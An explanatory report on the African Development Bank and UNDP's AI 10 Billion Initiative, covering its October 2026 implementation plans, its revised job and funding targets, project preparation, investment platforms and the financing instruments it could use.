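# The AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP

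## What the initiative is and what was announced in October 2026

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is a joint effort of the African Development Bank Group (the Bank) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) to bring public and private money into artificial intelligence across Africa. The Bank is a lender owned by African and non-African states. UNDP advises governments and runs development projects. The two launched the initiative in February 2026, hoping to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, and in October they announced that they were starting to carry it out.

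A UNDP delegation met Bank officials at the Bank's headquarters in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, from 5 to 7 October 2026, and UNDP (2026) published a statement about the visit on 12 October (the October release). Keyzom Ngodup Massally, who directs UNDP's AI Hub for Sustainable Development, led the delegation, which also included colleagues from a UNDP unit for investment and technical assistance. The AI Hub supplies most of the AI expertise on UNDP's side. Solomon Quaynor, the Bank's vice-president for private sector, infrastructure and industrialisation, and Nicholas Williams of its information and communication technology division led the Bank's side.

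The sponsors said they would begin with five countries and extend the work to twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they plan to analyse where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together. They also gave a funding figure of $1 billion a year over the next decade. This figure is less firm than the country schedule because it is stated as a condition. If the money comes, they said, the initiative "can contribute to" 25 million jobs and a gain of up to $1 trillion in Africa's gross domestic product (GDP).

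As examples of what the money would buy, the sponsors listed spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, payment and credit tools for market traders, quality and maintenance systems for factories, and software that helps staff in local clinics diagnose patients or choose treatments. They justified their role as organisers by arguing that governments, private investors and development finance institutions (DFIs, meaning publicly backed lenders or investors with a development purpose) already have the money for the energy, data and skills that AI needs, and lack only a shared focus. If so, coordination and good preparation could achieve a lot, but a shared focus will do much less if investors are staying out because they expect to lose money. The sponsors invited governments, private investors, DFIs and philanthropies to join.

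### The sponsors and what each brings

A development bank lends for projects that commercial banks tend to avoid because the projects are risky or take decades to pay for themselves. Its member states put up capital, which allows it to borrow from investors at low rates. It lends the proceeds to governments and companies for things like power lines, ports and farm credit. Countries that cannot afford these terms may qualify for concessional finance, which means grants, or loans on easier terms than the market offers.

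The Bank does both kinds of lending. The group consists of the African Development Bank itself, the African Development Fund, which handles concessional lending, and the smaller Nigeria Trust Fund. Donors replenish the African Development Fund every few years, and in December 2025 they agreed on $11 billion, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Brazzaville 2026 African Development Bank Group AfDB Annual Meetings*. That sum has to cover all kinds of needs in low-income countries, so it indicates the Bank's scale but not how much it might spend on AI.

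The Bank brings the initiative finance, research and ties to 54 African member states, which both part-own the Bank and borrow from it. It has offices in 44 African countries. A finance ministry that already has a road loan from the Bank knows its staff and procedures, which should make it easier to start discussing a data centre.

Of the two sponsors, only the Bank is a lender. UNDP, which works in 170 countries, contributes its country offices and the technical knowledge of the AI Hub. UNDP's role is mostly to do the work that comes before a loan.

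The AI Hub grew out of Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Italy and UNDP designed it together, according to UNDP's *African entrepreneurs are redefining how AI can drive sustainable development*. G7 leaders endorsed the plan at their 2024 summit in Borgo Egnazia, and the Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025. Italy's industry ministry backs the Hub and UNDP runs it, according to UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025). The Hub works with the 14 African partner countries of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme of cooperation with the continent. The Bank was one of the Hub's collaborators from the start and is a founding member of its steering group.

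So far the Hub has mainly provided computing time and introduced companies to each other. UNDP reported in *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* that some 130 African start-ups have used a supercomputer in Italy and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. The allocation was 1.5 million hours on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI systems. An equal split would give each start-up about 11,500 hours, or one chip running continuously for sixteen months. This is a real help to a small company, but arranging $1 billion of investment a year is a much larger task.

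### What it means to mobilise money

Most of the confusion about the initiative's headline number comes from the word "mobilise", which means getting others to invest, as distinct from spending one's own money. Suppose a development bank lends $20 million to a company building a data centre, and private investors add $80 million because the bank's involvement reassures them. The bank has spent $20 million and mobilised $80 million. The name "AI 10 Billion" therefore refers to a total that the sponsors hope will come from many sources. The sponsors did not announce a $10 billion fund in either February or October, and they gave no figure for their own share in the October release.

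South Korea's contributions to a trust fund at the Bank illustrate how small sums can support much larger ones. They had reached $132.82 million by 31 May 2026. About $50 million of this went to technical assistance and project preparation, meaning the studies, design and legal work that make a project ready for investors. The Bank reported in a release carried by allAfrica, *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026), that the $50 million had helped finance more than 40 operations and programmes worth a combined $6 billion or more. That is about $120 of operations for every dollar of preparation.

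The ratio is not a rate of return, because preparation is a cheap early part of any large project and some of those 40 operations would probably have found money without Korean help. The Bank also did not say how much of the $6 billion was its own lending, which would not count as mobilised money in the sense above. It gave a separate figure for mobilised money, saying that Korean funds had "helped mobilise" at least $4 billion, but this wording leaves it unclear how much of the credit belongs to Korea. The initiative's future totals will be hard to judge for the same reason, since several institutions can each claim credit for the same investment.

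The sponsors' choice of verb makes this harder, because the English text of the October release refers to "orchestrating" $1 billion a year. The Bank's French version, released on 14 October and carried by allAfrica as *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), uses the ordinary French word for mobilising. Development banks have agreed on methods for counting the private money they mobilise, but not the money they orchestrate, which could loosely include investments that governments and companies were going to make anyway.

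### From the June 2025 report to the October release

The initiative began with a study that the Bank published in June 2025, *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (the June 2025 report). The consultancy Bazara Tech wrote it as part of the work of a G20 group on digital policy. It projects up to $1 trillion in extra GDP by 2035, a figure the sponsors have repeated ever since. The Bank first publicised the study widely on 13 December 2025, in its announcement *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025). There, Williams said that the Bank was "ready to release investment" to support the study's recommendations, but did not name a sum.

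Bazara Tech also laid out a timetable in three phases: "ignition" from 2025 to 2027, consolidation from 2028 to 2031, and scale from 2032 to 2035. The sponsors later promised to reach twenty countries by the end of 2027, when the first phase ends. In December 2025, Ousmane Fall, the Bank's director for industrial and trade development, said that Africa's difficulty was no longer knowing what to do but doing it on time.

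The launch followed two months later, at the Nairobi AI Forum on 9 and 10 February 2026. The governments of Kenya and Italy hosted the forum with UNDP. About 650 people attended, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's report on the event, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026). Williams spoke for the Bank by video link. Afterwards the Bank announced a ten-month roadshow in which its staff would visit governments, companies and development partners to seek their support.

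Accounts of what the sponsors launched in Nairobi differ. The Bank's release, which eTrade for all copied as *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, describes the initiative as already a "co-designed partnership". The forum's organisers called the event a "co-design launch" and said that UNDP and the AI Hub had "initiated co-design" with the Bank and private partners. The Embassy of Italy in Kenya and UNDP both published the organisers' statement as *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). The organisers' version fits later events better, because design work that had only just begun in February would help explain why the sponsors were still meeting in October to settle how to start.

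The organisers were also more specific about spending. They expected "phased commitments" to support AI companies from first prototype to loans and share capital, along with core data infrastructure, regional "data embassies" and technical help for AI policies. A data embassy usually means a data centre that holds one country's data on another country's soil under the first country's law.

News of the launch spread later in the month, and Onyeagoro (2026) republished the Bank's text on 24 February in *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption*. Some coverage made the plan sound more certain than it was. ITWeb Africa's *AfDB, UNDP launch $10bn AI initiative for Africa* opened by describing a "$10 billion project", though its next lines made clear that the partners still had to raise the money.

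In September 2026 the Bank, the AI Hub, Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, opened free online courses on AI to African officials. The Bank called this the first step in carrying out the recommendations of the June 2025 report, in a release published by allAfrica as *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). Training is a sensible start because officials who do not understand AI will struggle to buy it well, and one of the courses covers procurement. It is also cheap, and gives little indication of whether large investments will follow.

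The roadshow had run for about eight of its ten months by the time of the Abidjan meeting. The sponsors' October release did not mention the roadshow or name any government, company or investor that had joined because of it.

Two other plans from the same autumn have similar names and are easy to mistake for this one. On 9 September 2026 the Bank and South Korea signed a letter of intent for a Korea-Africa AI hub. It would probably sit in Korea and draw on Korean public and private money, and the agreement does not formally connect it to the AI Hub in Rome. In November Akinwumi Adesina, the Bank's president until 2025, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund as the anchor of a wider $50 billion effort, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. The matching sum is likely to cause confusion, but Adesina no longer speaks for the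 Bank, and he proposed a fund, whereas the AI 10 Billion Initiative is an attempt to steer money that other institutions hold.

### What changed between February and October

The sponsors' targets in October differ from those that the Bank gave at the launch.

| | Bank's launch release, February 2026 | October release, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | $1 billion a year over the next decade |
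| Jobs | Up to 40 million new jobs by 2035 | 25 million jobs |
| Countries | No number and no schedule | Five at first, twenty by the end of 2027 |
| Next step | Ten-month roadshow | Analysis, project preparation and an investment platform in each country |
| Gain in GDP | $1 trillion by 2035 | Up to $1 trillion by 2035 |

The total is the same, since ten years at $1 billion make $10 billion, but the new wording makes it easier to hold the sponsors to account. Almost any outcome would satisfy "up to $10 billion by 2035", and a reader could not have called the initiative late before the 2030s. A yearly figure allows a first check at the end of 2027. However, a decade that starts in October 2026 ends in the autumn of 2036, after the original deadline. The two versions agree only if the sponsors count 2026 as the first year, which would have left them less than three months to raise the first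 $1 billion.

The jobs figure fell by more than a third, from 40 million to 25 million. The forum organisers' February statement had put it even higher, at up to 45 million, so three figures circulated within eight months, two of them for the same event. The wording also became weaker. In February the Bank wrote of resources that would "unlock" new jobs, while in October the sponsors said only that the initiative can contribute to them. The English text gives no date for the 25 million jobs, but the Bank's French version keeps 2035.

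The sponsors did not explain the reduction in the October release. They left the $10 billion total and the $1 trillion projection unchanged, so it cannot follow from a smaller budget or a lower growth forecast. That leaves a different way of counting jobs, or a lower estimate of how many jobs a given amount of growth creates. Either would be a reasonable correction, but without the calculation, an outsider cannot tell whether 25 million is a better estimate than 40 million or only a more cautious one.

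The emphasis changed along with the numbers. In February the sponsors talked about start-ups, data infrastructure and Africa as a centre of AI innovation. By October they had put productivity first, meaning how much farms, shops, factories, banks and clinics produce with the workers they have. Quaynor said "productivity is the measure" by which the Bank judges AI's promise. This moves the initiative closer to the June 2025 report, whose growth projection depends far more on ordinary businesses using AI than on African companies building it.

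### Which five countries

The sponsors did not name the first five countries in either the English or the French version of the October release, and no later announcement naming them had been found by early December 2026. Both versions link to a programme brief on the "AI 10 Billion Productivity Programme", which is the most likely place to find a list. The release contains no criteria for choosing countries and no date by which work in the first five will start.

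The AI Hub's existing partners are the obvious candidates to begin with. At the Hub's opening in 2025, UNDP singled out the governments of Egypt, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire as leading collaborators, and Ghana joined Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire as a partner in an AI infrastructure programme. Kenya also hosted the launch. These countries are only a guess, however, and the Bank may begin elsewhere, for instance where it already has a power or broadband project under way. The Mattei Plan had 14 African partner countries when the Hub opened, so even if all 14 took part, the sponsors would have to recruit at least six more from outside that group to reach the later target of twenty.

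The sponsors have given themselves less than fifteen months from the October release to reach twenty countries. Whether that is ambitious depends on what they mean by reaching a country. A team could finish a desk study of twenty economies in that time, but preparing projects in twenty countries to the point where investors will sign is a much bigger job. The sponsors did not specify in the release which of the two they will count.

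## How the initiative is meant to work in each country

The sponsors' work in each country has three stages: an analysis, project preparation and an investment platform. The platform would include governments, investors and regional economic communities, the blocs through which neighbouring African states trade and agree common rules.

The October release does not specify which sponsor would lead each stage or what any stage would cost. UNDP will probably handle most of the analysis and early preparation, because it already runs several programmes that do similar work. Staff from one of these programmes, the Platform for Investment Support and Technical Assistance (PISTA), joined the UNDP delegation in Abidjan.

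### Analysing where AI could help

Work in each country is meant to begin with an analysis because institutions tend to finance separate pieces of a problem. UNDP's *Financing for systems* (2026), a blog post from November, describes how investors usually judge one deal at a time, donors fund projects in fixed cycles, and governments budget ministry by ministry. Each choice makes sense for the institution making it, but the results often do not fit together.

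UNDP's main example comes from Dakar, where most taxi drivers are young and rent old diesel cars by the day. They earn too little to buy a car and have no credit history, so banks refuse them loans. Taxis make up about 5% of the city's vehicles and cause an estimated 25% of its air pollution. UNDP's Senegal office studied this as a single problem, whereas separate ministries would divide it into jobs, credit and transport. UNDP (2026) announced that PISTA had chosen an electric taxi programme in Dakar for support in May 2026, which appears to move work on the same problem from analysis into preparation. UNDP called its cases early signals rather than proof.

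It is unclear whether the partners will analyze each country jointly. UNDP wrote of a "single country analysis", which could mean one study shared by all partners or just a study of one country. In its French text, carried by allAfrica, the Bank promises only an analysis specific to each country. A shared study would take longer to agree on, but it would do more to stop ministries and lenders from working at cross purposes.

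The sponsors can draw on a readiness index that Bazara Tech built for the African Development Bank's June 2025 report. It rates every African country out of 100 on five equally weighted pillars.

| Pillar | Africa's score | Examples of progress in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 45 | Reusable health data in Ghana and farm data in Rwanda |
| Compute and digital infrastructure | 22 | Clusters of AI chips in South Africa and Nigeria |
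| Skills | 29 | Training for engineers in Kenya and Senegal |
| Trust and governance | 36 | AI guidelines in Mauritius and Egypt |
| Innovation and capital | 28 | Over $500 million raised by AI-related start-ups since 2021 |

The five scores average 32, compared with 68 for Bazara Tech's comparison group of 18 G20 economies and 46 for the rest of the world.

A country's lowest score is not always where it is furthest behind the G20. Africa's score of 36 for trust and governance is its second highest, but it is 42 points below the G20's, compared with a gap of 32 points in skills. A government that looked only at its lowest score might buy computers first and put off writing rules for AI.

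The averaging also conflicts with the report's own theory. Bazara Tech argued that data, compute, skills, trust and capital produce results only when they improve together, and compared them to a flywheel. In an average, however, a high score on one pillar makes up for a low score on another. A country with 50 on four pillars and zero for compute would score 40, well above the African average, although by the flywheel theory it could do very little. An analyst would learn more from the five separate scores than from the combined one.

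France's development agency (AFD) publishes a different index, which measures countries' potential to attract AI investment. The world average is 53, and more than 80% of countries fall in the second or third of its four stages (AFD, 2026). The two indices use different scales, so an African country's score of 32 on the other index cannot be compared with AFD's average of 53. But a finance ministry hoping to attract private money might find the French index more relevant.

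Neither index shows where in a country's economy AI would help most. Two countries that both score 32 may need different projects if one depends mainly on cocoa and the other has a large textile industry. Identifying the right projects takes local evidence, such as data on crop yields, clinic staffing and machine breakdowns, as well as conversations with the people who would use the tools. A useful analysis would produce a short list of problems worth solving, with the estimated value of solving each one and the obstacles to doing so.

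### Four types of country

Bazara Tech went one step beyond scores and sorted the 54 countries into four types, using a capability score and the weight of each country's market. It gave three of the types a different first task:

- **Foundation Builders** should get digital identity and basic cybersecurity working in at least half of their districts.
- **Scale Accelerators** should open at least one AI "sandbox" outside financial technology. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.
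- **Catalytic Agents** should publish an audit of the computing capacity under national control and a register of AI risks.

The fourth type is the Innovation Hubs. The think tank WATHI's summary of the report lists no separate first task for them. Bazara Tech also advised governments of every type to reserve 5% of their technology purchasing for open-source tools that serve the public.

The tasks partly show how the types differ, since a country can audit only computing capacity it already has. The tasks were all due by December 2026. The initiative has not yet named its first countries, so it is unlikely to have helped any country meet that deadline.

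The types are a reasonable first guess about a country, but they could mislead officials who apply them mechanically. Lenders need to know who a borrower is, so a credit tool for market traders may well have to wait for digital identity, but a spoken advice service for farmers could work on ordinary phones without it. If a country classed as a Foundation Builder finished its identity system before trying anything else, it would needlessly delay the advice service.

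More than 500 million Africans lack a verifiable digital identity. Where this is the obstacle, UNDP has the Africa Accelerator for Digital Public Infrastructure, which deals with shared systems that many other services rely on, such as digital identity. UNDP launched it in June to help governments assess their digital readiness, strengthen safeguards and design national programmes that investors can finance (UNDP, 2026).

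At that launch, Ahunna Eziakonwa, who directs UNDP's Africa bureau, said the biggest barrier was "the lack of structural financing and investment-ready national projects". This is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' argument that only a shared focus is missing. If she is right, a good analysis will not attract much money until somebody has paid to turn its findings into projects.

Another danger is that a consultant under pressure to meet the 2027 target could produce twenty similar reports, changing only the names and scores. Such reports would suit the continent poorly. OECD's *Harnessing AI in finance for financial inclusion in Africa* notes that African countries differ markedly in how prepared they are to adopt AI.

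### Preparing projects for finance

The developer of a power plant or transport link must pay for studies, permits, engineering, legal work and a financial plan before raising large sums. Funding this preparation is risky because nobody repays the money if the studies show that the project will not work. Banks and pension funds prefer to invest later, and many African projects never get far enough for them to consider.

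Africa50, an infrastructure investor backed by African governments and financial institutions, manages a fund meant to fill this gap for green infrastructure. The fund reached its first close, when it had enough commitments to begin, in August 2025 with $118 million from the Bank and others. A year later, Italy's state-backed promotional bank, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), added $40 million and the French DFI Proparco added $10 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa50 Secures $50m From European Dfis for Green Infrastructure Fund* (2026). This brought the total to $168 million, 42% of the $400 million target.

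Africa50 hopes that the full $400 million for project preparation could help create up to $10 billion of projects that investors could finance, or up to $25 of projects for every dollar of preparation. Each project would still have to raise its financing.

PISTA works on a smaller scale. Italy's environment ministry pays for it, and UNDP's climate centre in Rome has run it since June 2024. According to UNDP's *PISTA*, the help a project gets depends on its stage. Projects still at the design stage get support with feasibility and with environmental and social safeguards. For more mature projects, PISTA looks for financiers and helps structure the deal. It sometimes also works on government policy, if regulations are keeping investors away.

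In 2025, PISTA gave just over $2.5 million in grants to 16 projects across Africa, an average of about $160,000 each (UNDP, 2025). It aims to unlock up to $500 million, or $200 for every dollar granted. A programme that pays for one study can claim the same project as a fund that pays for nearly all the studies, and its ratio will look much better. PISTA's target ratio is eight times that of Africa50's fund, but this doesn't show that PISTA is eight times as effective.

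The share of prepared projects that go on to raise financing would be a more useful figure, but there is little evidence on it. In an article carried by allAfrica on Africa50's fund, Daba Finance named this share as the next thing to watch but gave no number. UNDP's figures for PISTA don't show it either, because they are for financing that UNDP hopes to unlock.

Outsiders can easily misjudge progress, because a groundbreaking ceremony is weak evidence that a project has its funding. In May 2025, for example, Zambia's energy minister attended the groundbreaking of Cooma Solar, a 60-megawatt plant that is to supply more than 65,000 homes and businesses. UNDP's *Financing the Green Transition* (2025), published in June, reports that PISTA was still advising on the transaction and improving the environmental assessment to help the project reach financial close, the point at which all the funding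 agreements are in place.

The number of projects the initiative needs to meet its target depends on their size. PISTA is helping a company in Senegal develop a refrigerated warehouse near Dakar with room for 10,000 pallets, at a cost of $19 million to $20 million. If the initiative's projects were about that large, it would have to close 50 of them a year to reach $1 billion annually. PISTA's latest call for proposals offers up to $450,000 per project, according to UNDP's *Green Investments* (2026). At that rate, preparing 50 projects a year would cost $22.5 million if all of them succeeded, and closing 50 would cost $45 million if half of those prepared failed. Large donors could afford these sums, but somebody has to commit the money in advance, and the sponsors announced no preparation budget in October.

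iAfrica reported that the launch plan included proof-of-concept projects, so many AI projects will be small. A lender's legal and due diligence costs do not shrink in proportion to the loan, so assessing a $500,000 software project can cost the lender more than the loan could earn. UNDP described the same problem in Senegal, where small companies are too large for small grants but too small or risky for ordinary bank credit. The sponsors could bundle similar projects into one loan or work through local banks, but either approach would need its own preparation.

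AI also becomes outdated faster than infrastructure. A sunlight survey for a solar plant stays useful for years, but the price and quality of AI models can change during a feasibility study. Preparation for AI should probably rely more on short trials with real users and leave the choice of model until late.

PISTA may not be able to help most of the initiative's projects, because its mandate is climate. The projects that UNDP named from its May 2026 selection included solar power in Angola, a power plant in Côte d'Ivoire that burns cocoa waste, and fertiliser made with green hydrogen in Uganda, and none was an AI project. An advice service that helps farmers cope with drought could qualify, but diagnostic software for a clinic probably would not. The closest precedent is in Senegal, where UNDP and the agriculture ministry wrote a concept note on digital services for farmers under a separate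 Italian programme. A concept note is an early step in preparing a project, well before the studies that a lender would want to see.

### Bringing investors to the table

It is unclear whether the sponsors intend the investment platform to be a permanent body with staff and rules or little more than a series of meetings, because their English text uses the word "convening" while the French version uses wording that means setting one up. In either case, the platform is meant to secure signed financing for the prepared projects. The Bank planned to use its roadshow to seek participants in major capitals around the world as well as in African countries, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub (2026).

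Ethiopia has something close to a country platform for small businesses. Its central bank, its capital market regulator and UNDP jointly run an Innovative Finance Lab, which designed a $100 million facility to invest in funds that back young Ethiopian companies. The facility appointed a private manager, Kuramo Capital, in 2024. In June 2025, UNDP still described PISTA's work on the facility's environmental screening as a future task. Involving the regulators from the start is an advantage because they can change the rules that keep investors out, but the money still takes years to reach companies.

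The Bank's own experience is mostly on a continental scale. Its Africa Investment Forum brings investors and project owners together at the yearly Market Days. The forum also produced the Growth and Resilience Platform for Africa (GRAf), through which several institutions invest together. The Bank and CDP signed a letter of intent for GRAf in July 2024 and an agreement that December. Ranjan (2024), in *African Development Bank and CDP Launch €750 Million Growth and Resilience Platform*, reported that the two planned to channel up to €400 million through it over five years. They hope to mobilise €750 million in total for food security, small businesses and infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Africa Investment Forum*.

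A third institution, Morocco's CDG Invest, joined at the Market Days a year later (African Development Bank, *Africa Investment Forum*, 2025). That was 17 months after the letter of intent. The two founders together contribute at most €80 million a year. The agreements cover how to invest, and every company or project that GRAf backs will still need its own approval and contract.

The number of deals closed is a better test of a forum than the number announced, because investors can express interest at an event without committing anything. CDP's chief executive, Dario Scannapieco, told an Italian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that CDP had approved about €3.3 billion under the Mattei Plan since 2024 and had signed contracts for €1.7 billion of it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piano Mattei*. The share was similar for the Italian climate fund that CDP manages, with €900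 million signed out of €1.7 billion.

Scannapieco attributed the difference to the time that technical procedures take, so many of the remaining deals may still be signed. But about half of the money had no contract, even though a lender had already examined and approved the projects, which puts them well ahead of anything a company pitches at a forum. If the initiative counted approvals as results, it could report $1 billion long before companies and ministries had any money to spend.

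The June 2025 report helps explain why the sponsors included regional economic communities. Bazara Tech warned that gains would shrink if only eight or ten countries became ready for AI, because regional infrastructure would be underused. It proposed shared data centres for each region and yearly regional scorecards to show which governments were keeping their promises. Small countries have the most to gain from sharing, but decisions are slower because a regional project needs several governments to agree on data rules and on who pays.

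UNDP has also started another scheme that overlaps heavily with this one. On 13 October 2026, one day after the October release, it launched an Investment Accelerator to help developing countries improve investment rules, prepare projects, engage investors and carry the projects out. The accelerator could therefore help after a platform meeting, when a deal can easily stall for lack of a permit. Its development bank partners are the World Bank Group, the European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. UNDP mentioned neither the African Development Bank nor the AI initiative in the announcement, although it described PISTA as one of the partnerships the new work builds on.

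A ministry could therefore receive offers from PISTA, the digital infrastructure accelerator, the Investment Accelerator and the AI initiative to make its projects ready for investors. This could plausibly happen in Ghana, which already hosts a pilot of UNDP's new cooperation with the World Bank and works with the AI Hub on infrastructure. One country office could coordinate the programmes well, but if each kept its own list of projects, UNDP would add to the fragmentation that its staff complained about in November.

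### A hypothetical project: spoken advice for farmers

Suppose an imaginary country joins the initiative. It scores 26 on the readiness index, with its best result in data and its worst in compute, and Bazara Tech's method classifies it as a Foundation Builder. The figures are invented to show how the stages connect.

The country analysis finds that maize farmers plant too late and lose part of the crop to pests, and that each government adviser serves 2,000 farms. It recommends a telephone service that answers farmers' questions in three local languages. It also finds that the weather office and the agriculture ministry do not share their records. The digital infrastructure accelerator starts helping them share these records, and the telephone service goes ahead without waiting for a national identity system.

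A preparation grant of $450,000 then pays for a trial with 3,000 farmers, a data agreement and a financial plan. PISTA can provide this grant only because the advice covers drought. In the trial, the software misinterprets one of the three languages too often to be safe, so the developers drop that language until they have better recordings.

The financial plan assumes a million users. The service will cost $8 million to build and $2.4 million a year to run. Farmers will pay $1 a year each and the ministry offers another $2 million a year, for a yearly income of $3 million. That leaves $600,000 a year, or $3 million over five years, to repay a loan with interest. The service can therefore borrow less than $3 million, so it needs more than $5 million in grants. Without preparation, a lender might have offered the full $8 million, and the project would have defaulted.

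On the investment platform, a donor offers $5.5 million and the Bank lends $2.5 million. The regional economic community finds a neighbouring country where farmers speak one of the same languages, and its government agrees to share the cost of future recordings. The finance ministry is the hardest to convince, because it approves spending one year at a time and the Bank wants a five-year commitment. If the ministry stopped paying in the third year, income would fall to $1 million against running costs of $2.4 million, and the service would close unless someone else paid the difference.

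The sponsors could report $8 million of investment when the deal is signed, and they would need 125 such deals to reach $1 billion in a year. They would have to wait a season or two to see whether farmers harvest more maize.

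## Where one billion dollars a year could come from

The sponsors have set a target for the initiative but have not published a budget. By early December 2026, ten months after the launch, no dedicated fund, approved loan or signed pledge under the initiative's name was publicly known. The Bank may have approved loans that fit the initiative without labelling them that way, but the sponsors named none in the October release.

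### What the sponsors have secured so far

The Bank's launch text from February is its most specific account of the form the money might take. According to eTrade for all, the Bank planned to buy shares in early proof-of-concept projects and also mentioned debt financing. It described unnamed "private partners" as co-designers of the initiative, so an outsider cannot tell whether any company has agreed to invest.

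In a statement published by UNDP, the organisers of the Nairobi forum listed the AI Hub's computing time for start-ups among the forum's achievements. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 1.5 million hours on AI chips would cost $3 million, or 0.3% of one year's goal. The AI Hub had arranged this computing time before the initiative began.

The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger sum, a $1 billion "AI for Development Initiative" for Africa, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 (Amonimo, 2025, *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa's AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit*). This was three months before the Nairobi launch. If the sponsors counted the pledge as money they had orchestrated, they could report meeting a full year's target without having changed anyone's plans.

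The Bank has also been signing letters of intent, including one with South Korea's National Information Society Agency that covers three years of cooperation on AI and digital services (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB Signs Three-Year AI Letter of Intent With Korea's NIA*). A letter of intent records that two institutions want to work together, but normally does not oblige either to pay for anything.

### How large the target is

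One billion dollars a year is tiny compared with the roughly $700 billion that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects five of the largest technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. In *Africa's $10 billion AI bet*, Mdlokovana (2026) called the initiative ambitious and necessary but "not enough on its own".

Whether $10 billion over ten years is enough depends on what the sponsors buy. According to UNDP, a coalition convened by the AI Hub put Africa's investment gap in computing alone at $30 billion. Spending the initiative's whole budget on computing would fill a third of that gap and leave nothing for farmers or clinics. But most of the uses the sponsors listed do not require Africa to match Silicon Valley's spending. For example, a telephone advice service can run on a model that somebody else has already paid to train.

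One billion dollars a year is a lot for the Bank. The whole group has recently approved something like $10 billion a year, and a large part of that goes to transport, energy and farming. If the Bank put 5% of its approvals into AI projects, it would supply about $500 million a year, and other investors would have to match that dollar for dollar to reach $1 billion. To find the 5%, the Bank would have to either increase its lending or take money from something else.

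The Bank's concessional money is tighter still. Donors agreed to give the African Development Fund $11 billion, the largest sum in its 53-year history, according to Semafor's *African Development Bank raises record $11 billion for key fund* (2025). That money must cover 37 low-income countries for three years. An equal split would give each country about $100 million a year for electricity, food, roads, trade and everything else. A $10 million AI project would use a tenth of one country's annual share.

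The target of $1 billion a year looks more manageable if many lenders share it. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that deals with private companies, committed $71.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to IFC's *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026). That total covers all developing countries and all industries, but $1 billion is only 1.4% of it. Development finance institutions could therefore reach the target among themselves if they had enough sound projects and a reason to report them under another organization's initiative.

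### The instruments

The money could reach a project as a loan to a government, a grant or a loan on easy terms, a purchase of shares, or a guarantee. Each puts the risk of failure on a different party.

A sovereign loan is a loan to a government. A ministry proposes a project, the Bank's staff assess it, and the Bank's board approves it. The government then signs the loan agreement, which parliament must ratify in many countries. The Bank pays out the money in stages as the work proceeds. Taxpayers repay the loan whether or not the project works. Sovereign loans suit things that a government must own or that earn no direct income, such as a digital identity system or a training programme for nurses.

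Concessional loans work in a similar way but cost the borrower less. Suppose a government borrows $20 million at 6% interest and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. It pays about $1.74 million a year and almost $35 million in total. On concessional terms of 1% over 40 years, it would pay about $610,000 a year and just over $24 million in total. These terms are invented, but the African Development Fund does offer low rates and long repayment periods. The Fund can also give grants instead of loans to countries at high risk of being unable to repay.

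The long repayment period is a poor match for some AI spending. A power line can last 40 years, but AI chips usually need replacing within about five. A government that bought chips with the concessional loan above would still be paying for them more than three decades after replacing them. It would do better to use such loans for electricity, cables and schools, and rent its computing.

When the Bank buys equity, it becomes a part-owner of a company or fund. It gains if the business grows and loses its stake if the business fails, and the government owes nothing either way. In April 2026 the Bank's board approved up to $15 million for the Alterra Africa Accelerator Fund, which invests in growing mid-sized companies in many industries, according to allAfrica (2026). The Bank hopes its presence will persuade pension funds and other large institutions to invest too. Such a fund could support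 a company that sells AI tools to factories, but its managers would choose the company and have no duty to prefer AI.

A guarantee is a promise to cover some or all of a lender's losses if borrowers don't repay. For example, local banks might lend $50 million to small businesses for AI tools, with a donor promising to absorb the first $10 million of losses. If the businesses fail to repay $8 million, the donor covers all of it. If they fail to repay $15 million, the donor pays $10 million and the banks lose $5 million. If everyone repays, the donor keeps its money and can guarantee another set of loans. Banks protected from the first losses may lend carelessly, so guarantors often require lenders to bear a share of every loss.

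The Bank is already expanding guarantees. It invested $125 million in African Trade and Investment Development Insurance (ATIDI), which insures investors against political and credit risks, and became its largest shareholder, according to allAfrica's *At Unga81 African Development Bank Group Builds Partnerships* (2026). The Bank and its partners want ATIDI to reach $2 billion in capital, which it would use to issue $20 billion in guarantees a year. An insurer can guarantee ten times its capital because it expects to pay out on only a small share of its guarantees. None of this money is reserved for AI, but an AI project could apply for cover.

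Guarantees matter because private investors have recently been moving away from this kind of project. Gibson (2026) reported in *WIF looks to unlock capital for development* that UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) had found a $32 billion fall in announced investment in data centres in developing economies. Foreign investment rose worldwide in the first half of 2026, but new projects announced in infrastructure, energy, health and food in developing countries fell by more than 25%. The Bank warned in November that Africa was gaining little from the global boom in AI investment, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*.

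The money exists, as the sponsors argue, but these figures suggest that it needs more than a shared focus, because its owners prefer to put it elsewhere. UNCTAD blamed high borrowing costs, weak project preparation, and political, regulatory and currency risks. A common list of priorities would not remove any of these, although good preparation and guarantees could reduce some.

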